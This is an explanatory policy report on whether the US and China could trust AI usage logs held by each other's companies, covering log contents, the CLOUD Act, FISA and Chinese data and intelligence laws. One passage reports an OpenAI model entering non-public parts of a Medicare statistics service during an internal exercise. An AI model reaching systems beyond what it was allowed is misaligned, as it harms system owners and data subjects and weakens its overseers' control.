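# Whether Rival States Could Trust AI Usage Logs Held by Each Other's Companies

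## What usage logs record and why a rival state would ask for them

A usage log is the record that an AI provider, the company that runs a model, keeps of the requests people and programs send to it. Providers use these logs for purposes such as billing customers, tracing faults and catching people who break the terms of service. If two states agreed to limit some uses of AI, each would want to know whether anyone on the other side had broken the limit. The log is the most obvious place to look, because it records most uses of a commercial model as they happen.

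The difficulty is that the provider holding the log answers to its home state, meaning the state whose laws and agencies can compel it to act. The rival state that would have to accept the log as evidence (here called the relying state) normally has no power over the provider. It would be judging the home state's conduct from records written by that state's own companies.

### One record, field by field

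Formats differ between companies, but a typical record has roughly the fields below. The entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Account | Customer 4471, an engineering consultancy; access key 12 |
| Time | 14 March, 02:16:08 UTC |
| Network address | 203.0.113.57 |
| Model version | Release of 1 February |
| Prompt | A settings file from a protective relay, and a question about which commands open the breaker remotely |
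| Output | About 800 words, naming two commands and the conditions under which the relay accepts them |
| Safety flag | "Critical infrastructure", score 0.71; answer allowed; human review pending |

A protective relay is a device that opens a circuit breaker when it senses a fault on a power line. Engineers at a consultancy have good reasons to ask how a relay takes commands, but so does somebody planning a blackout, and we can't tell from this record which of them was asking.

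The account field identifies a paying customer and an access key, which is a long password that the customer's software sends with each request. It does not necessarily show who sent the request, since keys can be shared or stolen. The network address may not identify the sender either, because it belongs to the last machine that passed the request on, which is often a rented server. A competent intelligence service would therefore be unlikely to appear under its own address.

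The time comes from a clock on the provider's server. It is mainly useful for putting records in order, because a plan for an attack is more likely to show up across forty requests over a week than in a single one. The model version is needed to run a request again later and check whether the model gives the recorded output. That check requires the same model with the same settings, which a product name alone rarely identifies.

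The prompt and output fields hold the substance of a log record. When the model works as an agent (carrying out a long task in many steps, with software tools), the prompt field accumulates the files the agent has opened and the results of commands it has run, while the output field holds its next command. One day's task can produce thousands of records, each almost meaningless on its own. The log covers only activity on the provider's systems, so it doesn't show what the consultancy did with the two commands afterwards.

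Unlike the rest of the log entry, the safety flag is a judgement. A classifier, usually a smaller model that scores how dangerous requests are, produced the 0.71, and the provider chose both the category and the score at which a request gets blocked. Another company might score the same prompt at 0.3. If a relying state only counted flags, its total would depend as much on the provider's thresholds as on attacks on power grids.

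The provider's own software writes all of this while it handles the request, on machines that the provider owns or rents, and no outside party confirms the record. The customer receives the output and later a bill, but does not see what the provider stored. The provider then copies the record to backups, a separate database for billing and statistics, the files of the team that reviews flagged requests, and sometimes data centres in several countries. Many providers delete the text of prompts and outputs after some weeks but keep billing figures for years, and some large customers negotiate terms that bar the provider from storing any text. A state that asks in September about a request made in March may find that the provider still has the account, time and size of the request but not its text.

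Often no single company holds the whole record. Suppose the consultancy bought its access through a cloud reseller, a company that offers other firms' models on its own computing service. The reseller may then hold the account details and the network address. Depending on the contract, it may also run the model, in which case the model's developer has little more than monthly totals. Or suppose the consultancy has built the model into an application that 300 engineers use at a dozen utilities. The provider records one account and one server address, and the engineers' names are in the consultancy's own log. Reassembling the record could take requests to two or three companies in as many countries, each bound by whatever access law applies to it.

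### What State B would need

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that no deployed model may help attack the other's power grid. Some months later, a substation in B fails. B's investigators find malicious code in the control system and suspect that someone used an AI model to help write it. They can't confirm this from the code alone, and testing the models on sale in A would show only what those models can do. B therefore asks to see the logs of a company in A to find out what someone actually did with a model.

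B could ask for a narrow search, for example for every request in March that mentions this make of relay. Or it could routinely ask for assurance that no customer of the company broke the agreement all year. The search can succeed by finding one incriminating record, but the assurance is reliable only if the log leaves nothing out.

A case involving a company and a friendly government, Australia's, illustrates such a claim. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI added that it had no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients. The less of the model's activity the company recorded, the less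 this statement can reassure Australia. B would also have to rely on the company's records, but with far less goodwill between the two sides.

B needs each record to be authentic, meaning that the provider wrote it at the time and nobody has changed it since. If someone in A lowers the safety score in the sample record from 0.71 to 0.07, or swaps the question about breakers for one about invoices, the record is no longer authentic.

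It also needs completeness, which means that every relevant use appears in the log. Deleting the sample record or switching logging off for one favoured account makes the log incomplete, even though each remaining record is still authentic. The log is also incomplete if the software writes a harmless prompt in place of the real one from the start. That record is authentic under the definition above, because it has not changed since it was written, but the real request appears nowhere. A method that proves nobody has touched a file since March therefore offers no protection against a file that was false in March. Completeness is also limited because some uses never pass through any provider's log, for instance when somebody runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

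Finally, B needs a way to check both properties without learning A's secrets, or A will refuse. The same log holds prompts from the provider's other customers, who include A's hospitals and law firms and perhaps its armed forces. A large collection of prompts and outputs is also useful for training a competing model. If the consultancy was honest, the prompt in the sample record contains the settings of a working relay in A's grid, and handing the record over would give B some of the knowledge that the agreement was meant to keep from attackers. B has secrets to protect too, since a request for every prompt that mentions one make of relay would reveal to A which equipment failed and how far B's investigators have got.

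Public debate often conflates two things A's government might do to the log, which are reading it and changing it. An agency can read the log by obtaining a copy, through a court order or otherwise, which leaves the original as it was. The government can change the log by ordering or persuading the company to delete or rewrite records, or by breaking in and doing so itself. A law that lets a government read company data does not automatically let it falsify that data. The provider's customers worry mainly that the government will read the log, while B worries mainly that it will change it. Reading still matters somewhat to B, because an agency that has read the log knows which records would be worth removing.

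The defences also differ, so an arrangement can deal thoroughly with one danger without reducing the other. Encryption keeps an agency from reading a record but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. If the provider gives B a short digital fingerprint of the log early on, B can detect any later change to the data, but the fingerprint doesn't keep A's agencies from reading the log.

### Where the US-China talks stand

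The real states most like A and B are the United States and China. They agreed in September 2026 to talk regularly about AI, but the talks have not yet covered evidence.

Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations a few days before their leaders met, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments published matching commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese version, which is otherwise nearly identical, calls the talks an AI dialogue. Both texts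 add a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents and contain little else about AI. The Chinese statement on the whole summit was one page long and light on details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, 2026).

The channel would let one government warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes found that, as of mid-November, there was still no published account of who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's earlier argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

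Such a channel gives B only what A chooses to send. B might never have found out alone that a model from one of A's companies had a part in the substation failure, so a report saying so would be useful, but if A reports that no model was involved, B has only A's word. Neither government has published a procedure for following up on an alert, and access to records could be the natural next step. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, thought cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but he warned that distrust could hinder even that.

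It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. When a reporter asked on 8 October for the date of the dialogue's first meeting, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department (*中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, from the financial news site Wallstreetcn). On 10 November, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of conversations "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce (*US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, IANS, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded more definite about his plans, which *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarised as a dialogue in Shenzhen that would share testing methods and set up the direct alert channel.

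Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither that account nor Bessent's remarks after the trip, which AsiaOne published in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mention a session of the dialogue. By early December neither government had announced one. Officials may have held a session quietly, or the two sides may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

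Bessent said the two presidents had agreed at the meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI jointly, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). This seems at odds with his position on the day of the summit, which Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. No means of checking compliance has been published, and the records that could be used to check it would belong to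 armed forces, which guard theirs more closely than any company does.

No public text from these talks gives either state access to usage logs or any other records from the other side's companies. The September commitments cover exchanging views and reporting incidents. Bessent's plan to share testing methods comes closest, but it covers how each country examines a model before release, not how anyone uses it afterward. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Rubio expects AI to come up.

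## The US case for court-supervised access to company records

Without an agreement between the two governments about records, each side's own law determines who can see a log. The US government tells foreign critics of its law that courts supervise access, since an American investigator must persuade an independent judge before obtaining what a customer typed. The main statute is the CLOUD Act of 2018 (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data), which lets US agencies demand records from companies wherever the companies store them. This defense is fairly strong for criminal investigations. However, it does not cover intelligence collection, and a judge who signs a warrant does not have to decide whether a log is accurate, which is what a state relying on the log most wants to know.

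### From a drug case to the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act amends the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers email and other communications that companies store for their customers. The older law bars these companies from disclosing the contents of communications, with some exceptions, and sets out how US federal and state agencies can compel them to do so. Agencies must meet a higher standard to obtain more revealing data. Swire and Daskal, two American lawyers who wrote a guide to the CLOUD Act for readers abroad, describe three levels, which would apply to a usage log roughly as follows.

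| Part of the log | What a US agency needs | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name and payment details | A subpoena, which some agencies can issue without a judge | Which account it is asking about |
| Other records without content, such as the size of each request and the model version | A court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
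| Prompts and outputs | A warrant from a judge | Probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime and that the text is evidence of it |

The left-hand column is partly inference, since Congress did not have AI logs in mind in 1986. The safety flag is especially hard to classify because the customer didn't write it, but a label such as "Critical infrastructure" reveals what the prompt was about.

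The statute itself requires less than the bottom row suggests. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018), the statute lets an agency obtain contents more than 180 days old with a subpoena or a court order short of a warrant, provided the agency notifies the customer. In 2010 a federal appeals court required a warrant for stored email, and the Justice Department then made that its general policy for stored content. Swire and Daskal think a later Supreme Court decision has effectively made the warrant mandatory.

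The 1986 law did not mention data stored abroad. In 2013 investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft customer's email account. Microsoft handed over the account information, which it kept in the United States, but refused to produce the emails. They were in a data centre in Dublin, although the company could have opened them from the United States. A federal court held Microsoft in contempt, but in 2016 an appeals court sided with the company, ruling that US laws apply only within the country unless Congress specifies otherwise.

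The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but Congress settled the question first by passing the CLOUD Act, which became law on 23 March 2018. Investigators got a new warrant under the Act, and in April the Court declared the old dispute moot because there was nothing left to decide. Justice Department officials say the Act only restored long-standing normal practice. Swire and Daskal think the department would probably have won even without the Act.

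Section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose communications and customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. A US provider therefore can't avoid disclosing a log by moving it to Dublin or Singapore if it can still retrieve it from there.

How courts apply the words "possession, custody, or control" depends heavily on the facts of each case. If a cloud reseller runs the model, for example, a warrant served on the developer may produce only monthly totals. The provider must also be subject to US jurisdiction. According to Swire and Daskal, a firm that does business only in Europe is not, but one that deliberately seeks American customers may be, wherever its head office is. The Act may therefore apply to a Chinese provider with a large American business. However, US courts have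 no means of issuing a warrant to a company outside US territory, so investigators would probably need to serve it on an office in the United States.

### When foreign law forbids disclosure

Obeying a US warrant can mean breaking another country's law. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask the court to cancel or narrow the demand (a motion to quash) if the provider reasonably believes that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the foreign law. The court can grant the motion if disclosure would in fact break that law and the interests of justice favour cancelling or narrowing the demand.

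The foreign state must also have an agreement with the United States under the Act, and China has none. Without one, a provider caught between a US warrant and a Chinese ban on disclosure could rely only on older, judge-made principles of respect for foreign sovereignty. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts and commentators have often described these principles as vague.

The agreements, known as executive agreements, also help foreign police. Normally, the Justice Department and a US judge must process their requests for the contents of communications, which can take many months. Under an executive agreement, police can send their own order straight to the US provider. The agreement removes the legal obstacle to answering but does not itself compel the provider to answer.

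Two agreements are in force, one with the United Kingdom since 2022 and one with Australia since 2024 (Deedman and Propp, 2025, *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement*). Each lapses after five years unless renewed, and the Justice Department has renewed the British one, according to the legal website Lawfare. A later Lawfare article reports that Canada has been negotiating since 2022 without reaching an agreement. Talks with the European Union resumed in March 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* page.

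Deedman and Propp report that Britain made 20,104 requests under its agreement in the two years to October 2024. Under 1 percent used the British power designed to produce evidence for trial. Most of the others were interception warrants, which in British law also cover stored messages. Prosecutors can rarely use the results of these warrants in court. So even between close allies, investigators use most of this data to guide their inquiries, and no court tests it as evidence.

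China would have difficulty qualifying, because a partner's law must give robust protection to privacy and civil liberties. Even if China did qualify, the agreements would be a poor tool for checking compliance with a treaty, because each order must concern a serious crime and identify a specific person, account or device. State B, whose substation failed, could ask for the prompts of a customer it already suspected, but not for every request that mentioned its make of relay, or for assurance that nobody had broken the rules all year. It also could not use the agreement to target US persons, who might be the obvious suspects.

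### Whether a chatbot counts as a covered provider

All of this applies only if an AI service is one of the two kinds of provider that the 1986 law covers. An electronic communication service, such as an email company, lets its users send or receive electronic communications. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing. A chatbot fits the second definition quite naturally, since it processes what the customer sends and usually stores the conversation. It fits the first less clearly, because the customer isn't communicating with another person.

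Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that exchanges with an AI model are electronic communications even though one party is a machine. US courts have treated exchanges between people and websites this way for more than 20 years, and have treated the words people type into search engines as contents. On this reasoning, both the prompt and the model's reply are contents, and an agency needs a warrant for them. Lawyers on a panel summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie also thought many chatbots probably count as both kinds of provider, but warned that a customer's constitutional claim to privacy could weaken when an AI agent passes data through several outside tools.

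A Homeland Security agent in Maine cited the Stored Communications Act when applying for a warrant to obtain a ChatGPT user's records from OpenAI. This suggests that the government also reads the Act as covering chatbot records, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an email case. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, but that warrant is sealed and its legal basis is unknown.

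If courts accept this classification, the warrant requirement and the ban on disclosure to outsiders will apply to chatbots. A ruling that chatbots are not covered would therefore remove a barrier against foreign governments as well as a protection for customers. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the same definitions also help determine which companies the government can use for intelligence collection. The ban on disclosure applies only to services offered to the public, so it would probably not cover the records of a model that a company ran only for its own internal tests, as in the Medicare incident that OpenAI disclosed to Australia.

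The Maine warrant is also the closest American precedent for the search that State B would want. A suspect had described some ChatGPT prompts in an anonymous online chat with an undercover officer. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) explains that investigators then took the prompts to OpenAI to find out who had typed them. Lawyers call this a reverse search because it uses the words to identify the person. The case concerned child safety and a single user, but Pfefferkorn observes that a company that can find one account from a prompt can presumably list every account that sent a similar one.

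Whether US law allows the broader version is disputed. The law professor Paul Ohm, whom Pfefferkorn cites, argues that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorise reverse searches and that they probably violate the Constitution. Under OpenAI's policy, a demand must "unambiguously identify" the accounts concerned. So even if the US government wanted to help B by searching a month of logs for one make of relay, the provider might have good grounds to refuse.

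### How often agencies ask for chatbot records

Government demands for these records are still few but are growing fast. The figures below are the numbers of requests the companies reported receiving. "Content" means prompts, outputs and uploaded files, while "non-content" means information such as names and payment details.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
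| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The latest request numbers on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, for the second half of 2025, are about eleven times those for the second half of 2024. They are very small compared with the number of weekly users, which Pfefferkorn puts at more than a tenth of the world's population. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts. It also disclosed data for 146 of the 224 non-content requests, but for only one of the ten emergency requests, in which an agency asks for data without the usual legal process because somebody's life or safety is at risk. OpenAI did not break these totals down by country, so they don't show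 how many requests came from American agencies.

Anthropic received no such requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it provided data for both content requests, which concerned eight accounts, and for seven of the 20 others. It also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. In a preservation request, an agency asks the company to keep data, typically for 90 days, while the agency seeks a warrant. This is useful when companies delete text after a few weeks. State B might need months to work out what happened to its substation, and it has no comparable way to stop a US provider from deleting data on schedule.

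### The State Department's argument

On 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent US diplomats a cable telling them to answer foreign objections to the CLOUD Act and to raise the matter with their counterparts by 19 December. The State Department has not published the cable, but Reuters reviewed a copy. *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the Reuters report, quotes Rubio as writing that the Act "should not be conflated" with the rules under which China obtains data.

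According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), Rubio wanted diplomats to argue that the US system has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and review by judges. They were also to say that many other countries have similar rules on data abroad, whereas China compels companies to hand data to the state without due process or a right of appeal. Rubio's immediate worry was that foreign rules meant to keep data out of US reach would shut American companies out of public contracts.

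The comparison with other countries is sound. Swire and Daskal quote a Justice Department list of 16 states, including Australia, Brazil, France and the United Kingdom, that claim the power to compel production of data stored abroad. They found the same approach in the European Union's proposal on electronic evidence, which made the data's location irrelevant.

The Microsoft case itself best supports the claim about safeguards. Microsoft refused to comply with a warrant from its own government, fought it for years and won on appeal. The government had to ask Congress for a new law to get the emails. Smaller challenges are routine, because any provider can object in court that a demand is unlawful or too burdensome. In most cases investigators must also name the account they want and get approval from a judge with no stake in the investigation before they can read any prompts.

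This should somewhat reassure a relying state. A government that can lose to a company in open court has less freedom to put quiet pressure on that company, and quiet pressure is much of what B fears. A provider whose lawyers are used to saying no is also more likely to resist an improper order about its logs. These are reasons to expect good behaviour, but they give B nothing it could check.

### The powers that the argument leaves out

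The CLOUD Act amended only the law on criminal investigations. As Swire and Daskal note, a different part of the US Code governs requests for intelligence purposes. Rubio's comparison is therefore uneven, because it sets only the American criminal procedure against everything that Chinese law lets the state demand. A rival government would be at least as interested in what US intelligence agencies can collect.

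Their broadest relevant power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies compel US providers to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the country. Each year a special court reviews the categories of intelligence that the government wants and its rules for choosing targets and handling the results. The court doesn't approve individual targets, so an agency can select the account of an engineer in Shanghai, for example, without showing a judge any evidence that the engineer has committed a crime. Judicial review, one of the safeguards that Rubio cited, is much more limited here than in the Microsoft case.

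In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years, to 20 April 2026, and widened the range of companies it covers. Even if the section lapses, a relying state would have to allow for further collection, because collection that the court has already approved can continue until the approval runs out, which may take up to a year. The older parts of FISA, under which a judge approves surveillance of a particular foreign power or its agent, have no expiry date.

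The FBI can also send a company a national security letter without a judge's approval. It can use the letter to get only limited information about who a user is, not prompts or outputs. The letter usually comes with an order not to reveal that it exists. If the company objects to the secrecy, the government has to justify it to a court.

In ordinary criminal cases too, a judge can forbid a provider to tell its customer about a demand for records if, for example, the news might lead someone to flee or destroy evidence. In 2017, after Microsoft sued over what it considered excessive use of these orders, the Justice Department told prosecutors to give specific factual reasons for requesting them and generally to limit them to a year.

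Transparency reports reveal little about how often these intelligence powers are used, because US law lets companies publish the numbers only in broad ranges. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 national security demands of all kinds, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. The true number of demands could be zero, or more than three times the number of content requests OpenAI received from law enforcement in the same months. Anthropic reports its figures a year late and gave a range of 0 to 99 for 2024. B couldn't tell from these ranges whether US intelligence agencies use chatbot records at all.

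None of these powers authorises an agency to change a log, but the secrecy is still a problem for B. Suppose an agency had copied customer 4471's records a week before B asked for them. A provider under a secrecy order could not lawfully mention it, so B could not tell from the provider's silence whether the records had been copied.

### What a warrant does not check

A judge who signs a warrant decides whether an agency may look at certain records, but doesn't examine the provider's logging software. The provider complies by producing the records it has. If someone had switched off logging for a customer in February, the provider could fully comply with a warrant for March by handing over only a name and an invoice. Abdalla reports that the technologist Matt O'Shaughnessy told companies and campaigners that what a government can obtain depends on what the company chose to keep and whether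 the company can link it to a user.

Trials add some checking. Under the federal rules of evidence, an employee can certify that the company made the record at the time, as a regular part of its business. The defence can dispute this and ask for the underlying data. The procedure generally works well enough in a drug case, because the email company has little reason to lie about its customer. In B's case, however, the provider and its government might both prefer the same answer, and B's investigators would have no right to question the employee who signed the certificate.

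### What keeps a US log from Beijing

Suppose B is China, and its police ask a US provider directly for customer 4471's prompts. The Stored Communications Act forbids the provider from handing them over. According to Swire and Daskal, the ban holds even when a foreign court has ordered disclosure and the case concerns a local crime by one of that country's own citizens. A provider that complied could face civil liability.

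The United States has its own blocking law, which forbids giving data to a foreign authority without permission. In *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits*, Salgado (2025), a former Google lawyer, describes such laws as a legitimate use of US sovereignty over companies under its jurisdiction. He says relaxing them is a strategic choice, not necessarily a favour. China's lawful route is to ask the US government for the data under the two countries' 2000 legal assistance agreement. A US court would have to approve the release of any prompts.

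The ban covers only contents, so the Act doesn't stop a provider from telling a foreign government when an account was active and which model it used. One of the ban's exceptions also allows disclosure with the customer's consent. The Act would therefore let an innocent consultancy clear its name by agreeing to show B its prompts, but B presumably couldn't get a guilty consultancy's prompts this way.

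The Justice Department partly closed the first gap in April 2025, when its rule on bulk sensitive data took effect. The rule bans some transactions that would give China and five other "countries of concern" access to large sets of Americans' personal data, and puts security conditions on others. The thresholds include more than 10,000 people for health or financial data, and more than 100,000 for combinations of identifiers, such as names linked to device or account numbers. A large provider's log would easily exceed these thresholds, but a single consultancy's records would not. The rule also covers anonymised and encrypted data.

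The rule mainly targets commercial dealings, such as selling data or hiring a vendor who can see it. It is less clear how it would apply to a provider that gave records to a Chinese regulator without payment. The rule exempts transactions that federal law or an international agreement authorises, so a deal between the United States and China could allow exchanges of log data that the rule would otherwise prohibit.

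Such a deal could not lift the older ban on disclosing prompts and outputs as easily. The European Union had considered negotiating outside the CLOUD Act, but Swire and Daskal concluded that a treaty, a different type of executive agreement or a new statute would each require a further vote in Congress. An agreement under the CLOUD Act takes effect after 180 days unless Congress objects, but only states that meet the Act's conditions on privacy and civil liberties qualify. A president who promised Xi direct access to American prompts would therefore probably need Congress to change the law first.

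## The Chinese case for keeping records under state control

An American provider can ask a court to reject its own government's demand for records. In China, the state largely decides which of its agencies can see a company's records and whether any records may go to a foreign authority. Chinese officials defend their control over foreign access as ordinary sovereignty. They argue that a foreign government that wants evidence from China should ask the Chinese government rather than pressure a company. This is a reasonable position on who should release a log, but it gives another state no grounds for believing the log's contents, because the government that approves the release can also call on the provider for secret help.

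### The duty to help intelligence agencies

Foreign critics most often cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which is short and general. The table below paraphrases an English translation of the law. The right-hand column applies each article to AI providers, which the law does not mention.

| Article | Provision | Possible meaning for a usage log |
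|---|---|---|
| 7 | Organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law, and protect any of its secrets they know | The provider must help and can't tell B about it |
| 8 | Intelligence work must follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations | The provider could object that a demand is unlawful |
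| 10 | Agencies use the necessary methods, means and channels, at home and abroad | A demand may concern foreign customers as well as Chinese ones |
| 14 | Agencies may require organisations and citizens to give necessary support, assistance and cooperation | An agency can ask for prompts, or for other help such as an engineer's time |

Other articles allow officers with the required papers to enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or take files. Officers can also use or requisition a company's communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment if necessary. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

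In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese law enforcement, saw a shift from defence to offence in China's security laws. The Counterespionage Law of 2014 already let officials enter premises and inspect records, and it obliged people to help stop foreign spies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges them to help China's own agencies gather intelligence. It does not define "intelligence", and the national interests that the agencies must protect include sustainable economic development. An earlier draft named enterprises among those who had to help. The final text refers only to "organisations", but Tanner doubted that the change would relieve companies much, because officers could approach their employees as citizens.

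The Chinese legal scholar Gu Bin reads the same law as defensive and subject to legal limits. The text partly supports this reading. Article 7 requires only help that is "according to law", and Article 11 directs the agencies to focus on foreign-backed acts that endanger China. Officers may not exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and any organisation can report them if they do. On this reading, a provider could presumably refuse to help hide an attack on B's power grid, since hiding it would not be defensive work.

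The limits in Article 8 may be sincere, but a provider that relied on them would have little chance of getting an independent court to enforce them. Tanner found no article that lets a company decline a demand and no procedure for suspending an improper one. Companies can complain, though perhaps only to the agencies themselves. Their lawyers have to be careful too, because rules issued in 2016 punish lawyers for statements the authorities consider a threat to national security. Tanner contrasts this situation with the United States, where companies have challenged national security letters in court.

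Some specialists in Chinese law think the wording of the law matters much less than the Party-state's practical power over firms. Donald Clarke, an American law professor, argued this in 2019 in response to a legal opinion that Huawei had submitted to US regulators. In his view, foreign governments should ask whether anything could stop the Chinese authorities from getting what they wanted from a company, whatever the statute required. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School made a related point in his 2024 essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*. A provider depends on the state for licences, and often for contracts and finance, so an official may not need to cite any article of the law.

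An opinion piece, *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (The Cipher Brief, 2024), argues that law is meaningless as a check on a party that holds itself above it, and points out that outsiders can't tell which companies the agencies have asked for help. If this is right, repealing Article 7 of the intelligence law would hardly make a Chinese log more credible. By the same reasoning, the existence of Article 7 is weak evidence that anyone has tampered with a log.

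None of these articles expressly authorises an agency to falsify company records. But "support, assistance and cooperation" is broader than anything in a US warrant, which only makes a company produce data it already has. A Chinese officer who wanted customer 4471's records deleted could describe the deletion as assistance. If the engineer who deleted them accepted that description, Article 7 would also forbid the engineer to tell B.

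### Storage in China and approval for foreign requests

China's Cybersecurity Law has been in force since 2017, and its latest amendments took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that operate networks to log the network's operation and any security incidents, and to keep these logs for at least six months. This could help B, because US providers mostly decide for themselves what to keep. However, the law might not require companies to log prompts. A record that customer 4471 connected at 02:16 from a certain address might be enough to comply. Six months is also short for an investigation like B's.

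The law also contains a data localization rule, which requires certain data to stay in the country or leave only under certain conditions. Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as major energy and telecommunications networks, must store in China the personal information and important data they collect there. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 extends the storage duty to other companies that handle personal information above an official threshold, which a popular chatbot would probably exceed. Tanner notes that the Cybersecurity Law also obliges network operators to cooperate with the police and state security. The localization rule therefore keeps the log where the agencies that B is worried about can easily obtain it.

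Companies can still send data abroad for ordinary business. Depending on the type and amount of data, they may have to pass a government security assessment, file a standard contract or obtain a certification. But Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law does the same for personal information. Under both articles, the authorities handle foreign requests according to treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A company that breaks Article 36 can be fined up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) in serious cases.

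These two articles cover only data stored in mainland China, so they would not apply to logs that a Chinese provider stored in Singapore when serving foreign customers from there. They also apply only when the recipient is a judicial or law-enforcement body. An inspectorate set up to check compliance with an AI agreement is arguably neither, although Chinese officials might well interpret the terms broadly.

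### Decree 835 and demands for data

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published Decree 835, a broader blocking law. It targets what China considers improper attempts by foreign states to apply their laws beyond their borders. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), found that the decree mostly consolidates tools China had built since 2020 and gives them higher legal rank.

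The Ministry of Justice leads the process. According to the translation in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), it considers whether the foreign measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations. It may also weigh "other factors". The decree does not list improper measures, as the law firm White & Case points out in *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* (2026), so companies must wait for the ministry to decide each case.

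If the ministry finds a measure improper, it may announce this publicly. After that, nobody may carry out the measure or help others do so. A Chinese company that urgently needs to comply can apply to the ministry for permission.

The penalties come in stages, according to *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (CTILS, 2026), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office. A company that ignores an announcement faces no administrative penalty at first, though Chinese parties harmed by its conduct can sue it. Officials may then summon the company and tell it to stop. They may also issue a prohibition order, which forbids a named organisation or person from carrying out the foreign measure. Violating this order can lead to fines and to restrictions on trade, travel and cross-border data transfers. The conduct is criminal only if it breaks some other Chinese law.

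The decree also creates a "malicious entity list" for foreign organisations and individuals that promote or take part in improper measures. Those listed can face visa bans, frozen assets and a ban on receiving data from anyone in China, among other consequences, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). These can extend to organisations that a listed party controls or helps to run. The Global Law Office lawyers expect the list to be used mainly against politicians, think tanks and advisers, but the wording would also cover a foreign company that helped investigators extract a log.

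China issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, under older rules from 2021. Reed Smith reports that the Ministry of Commerce told Chinese citizens and organisations not to comply with US sanctions on five petrochemical companies accused of dealing in Iranian oil. That order did not involve data, but both known uses of Decree 835 have concerned demands for data.

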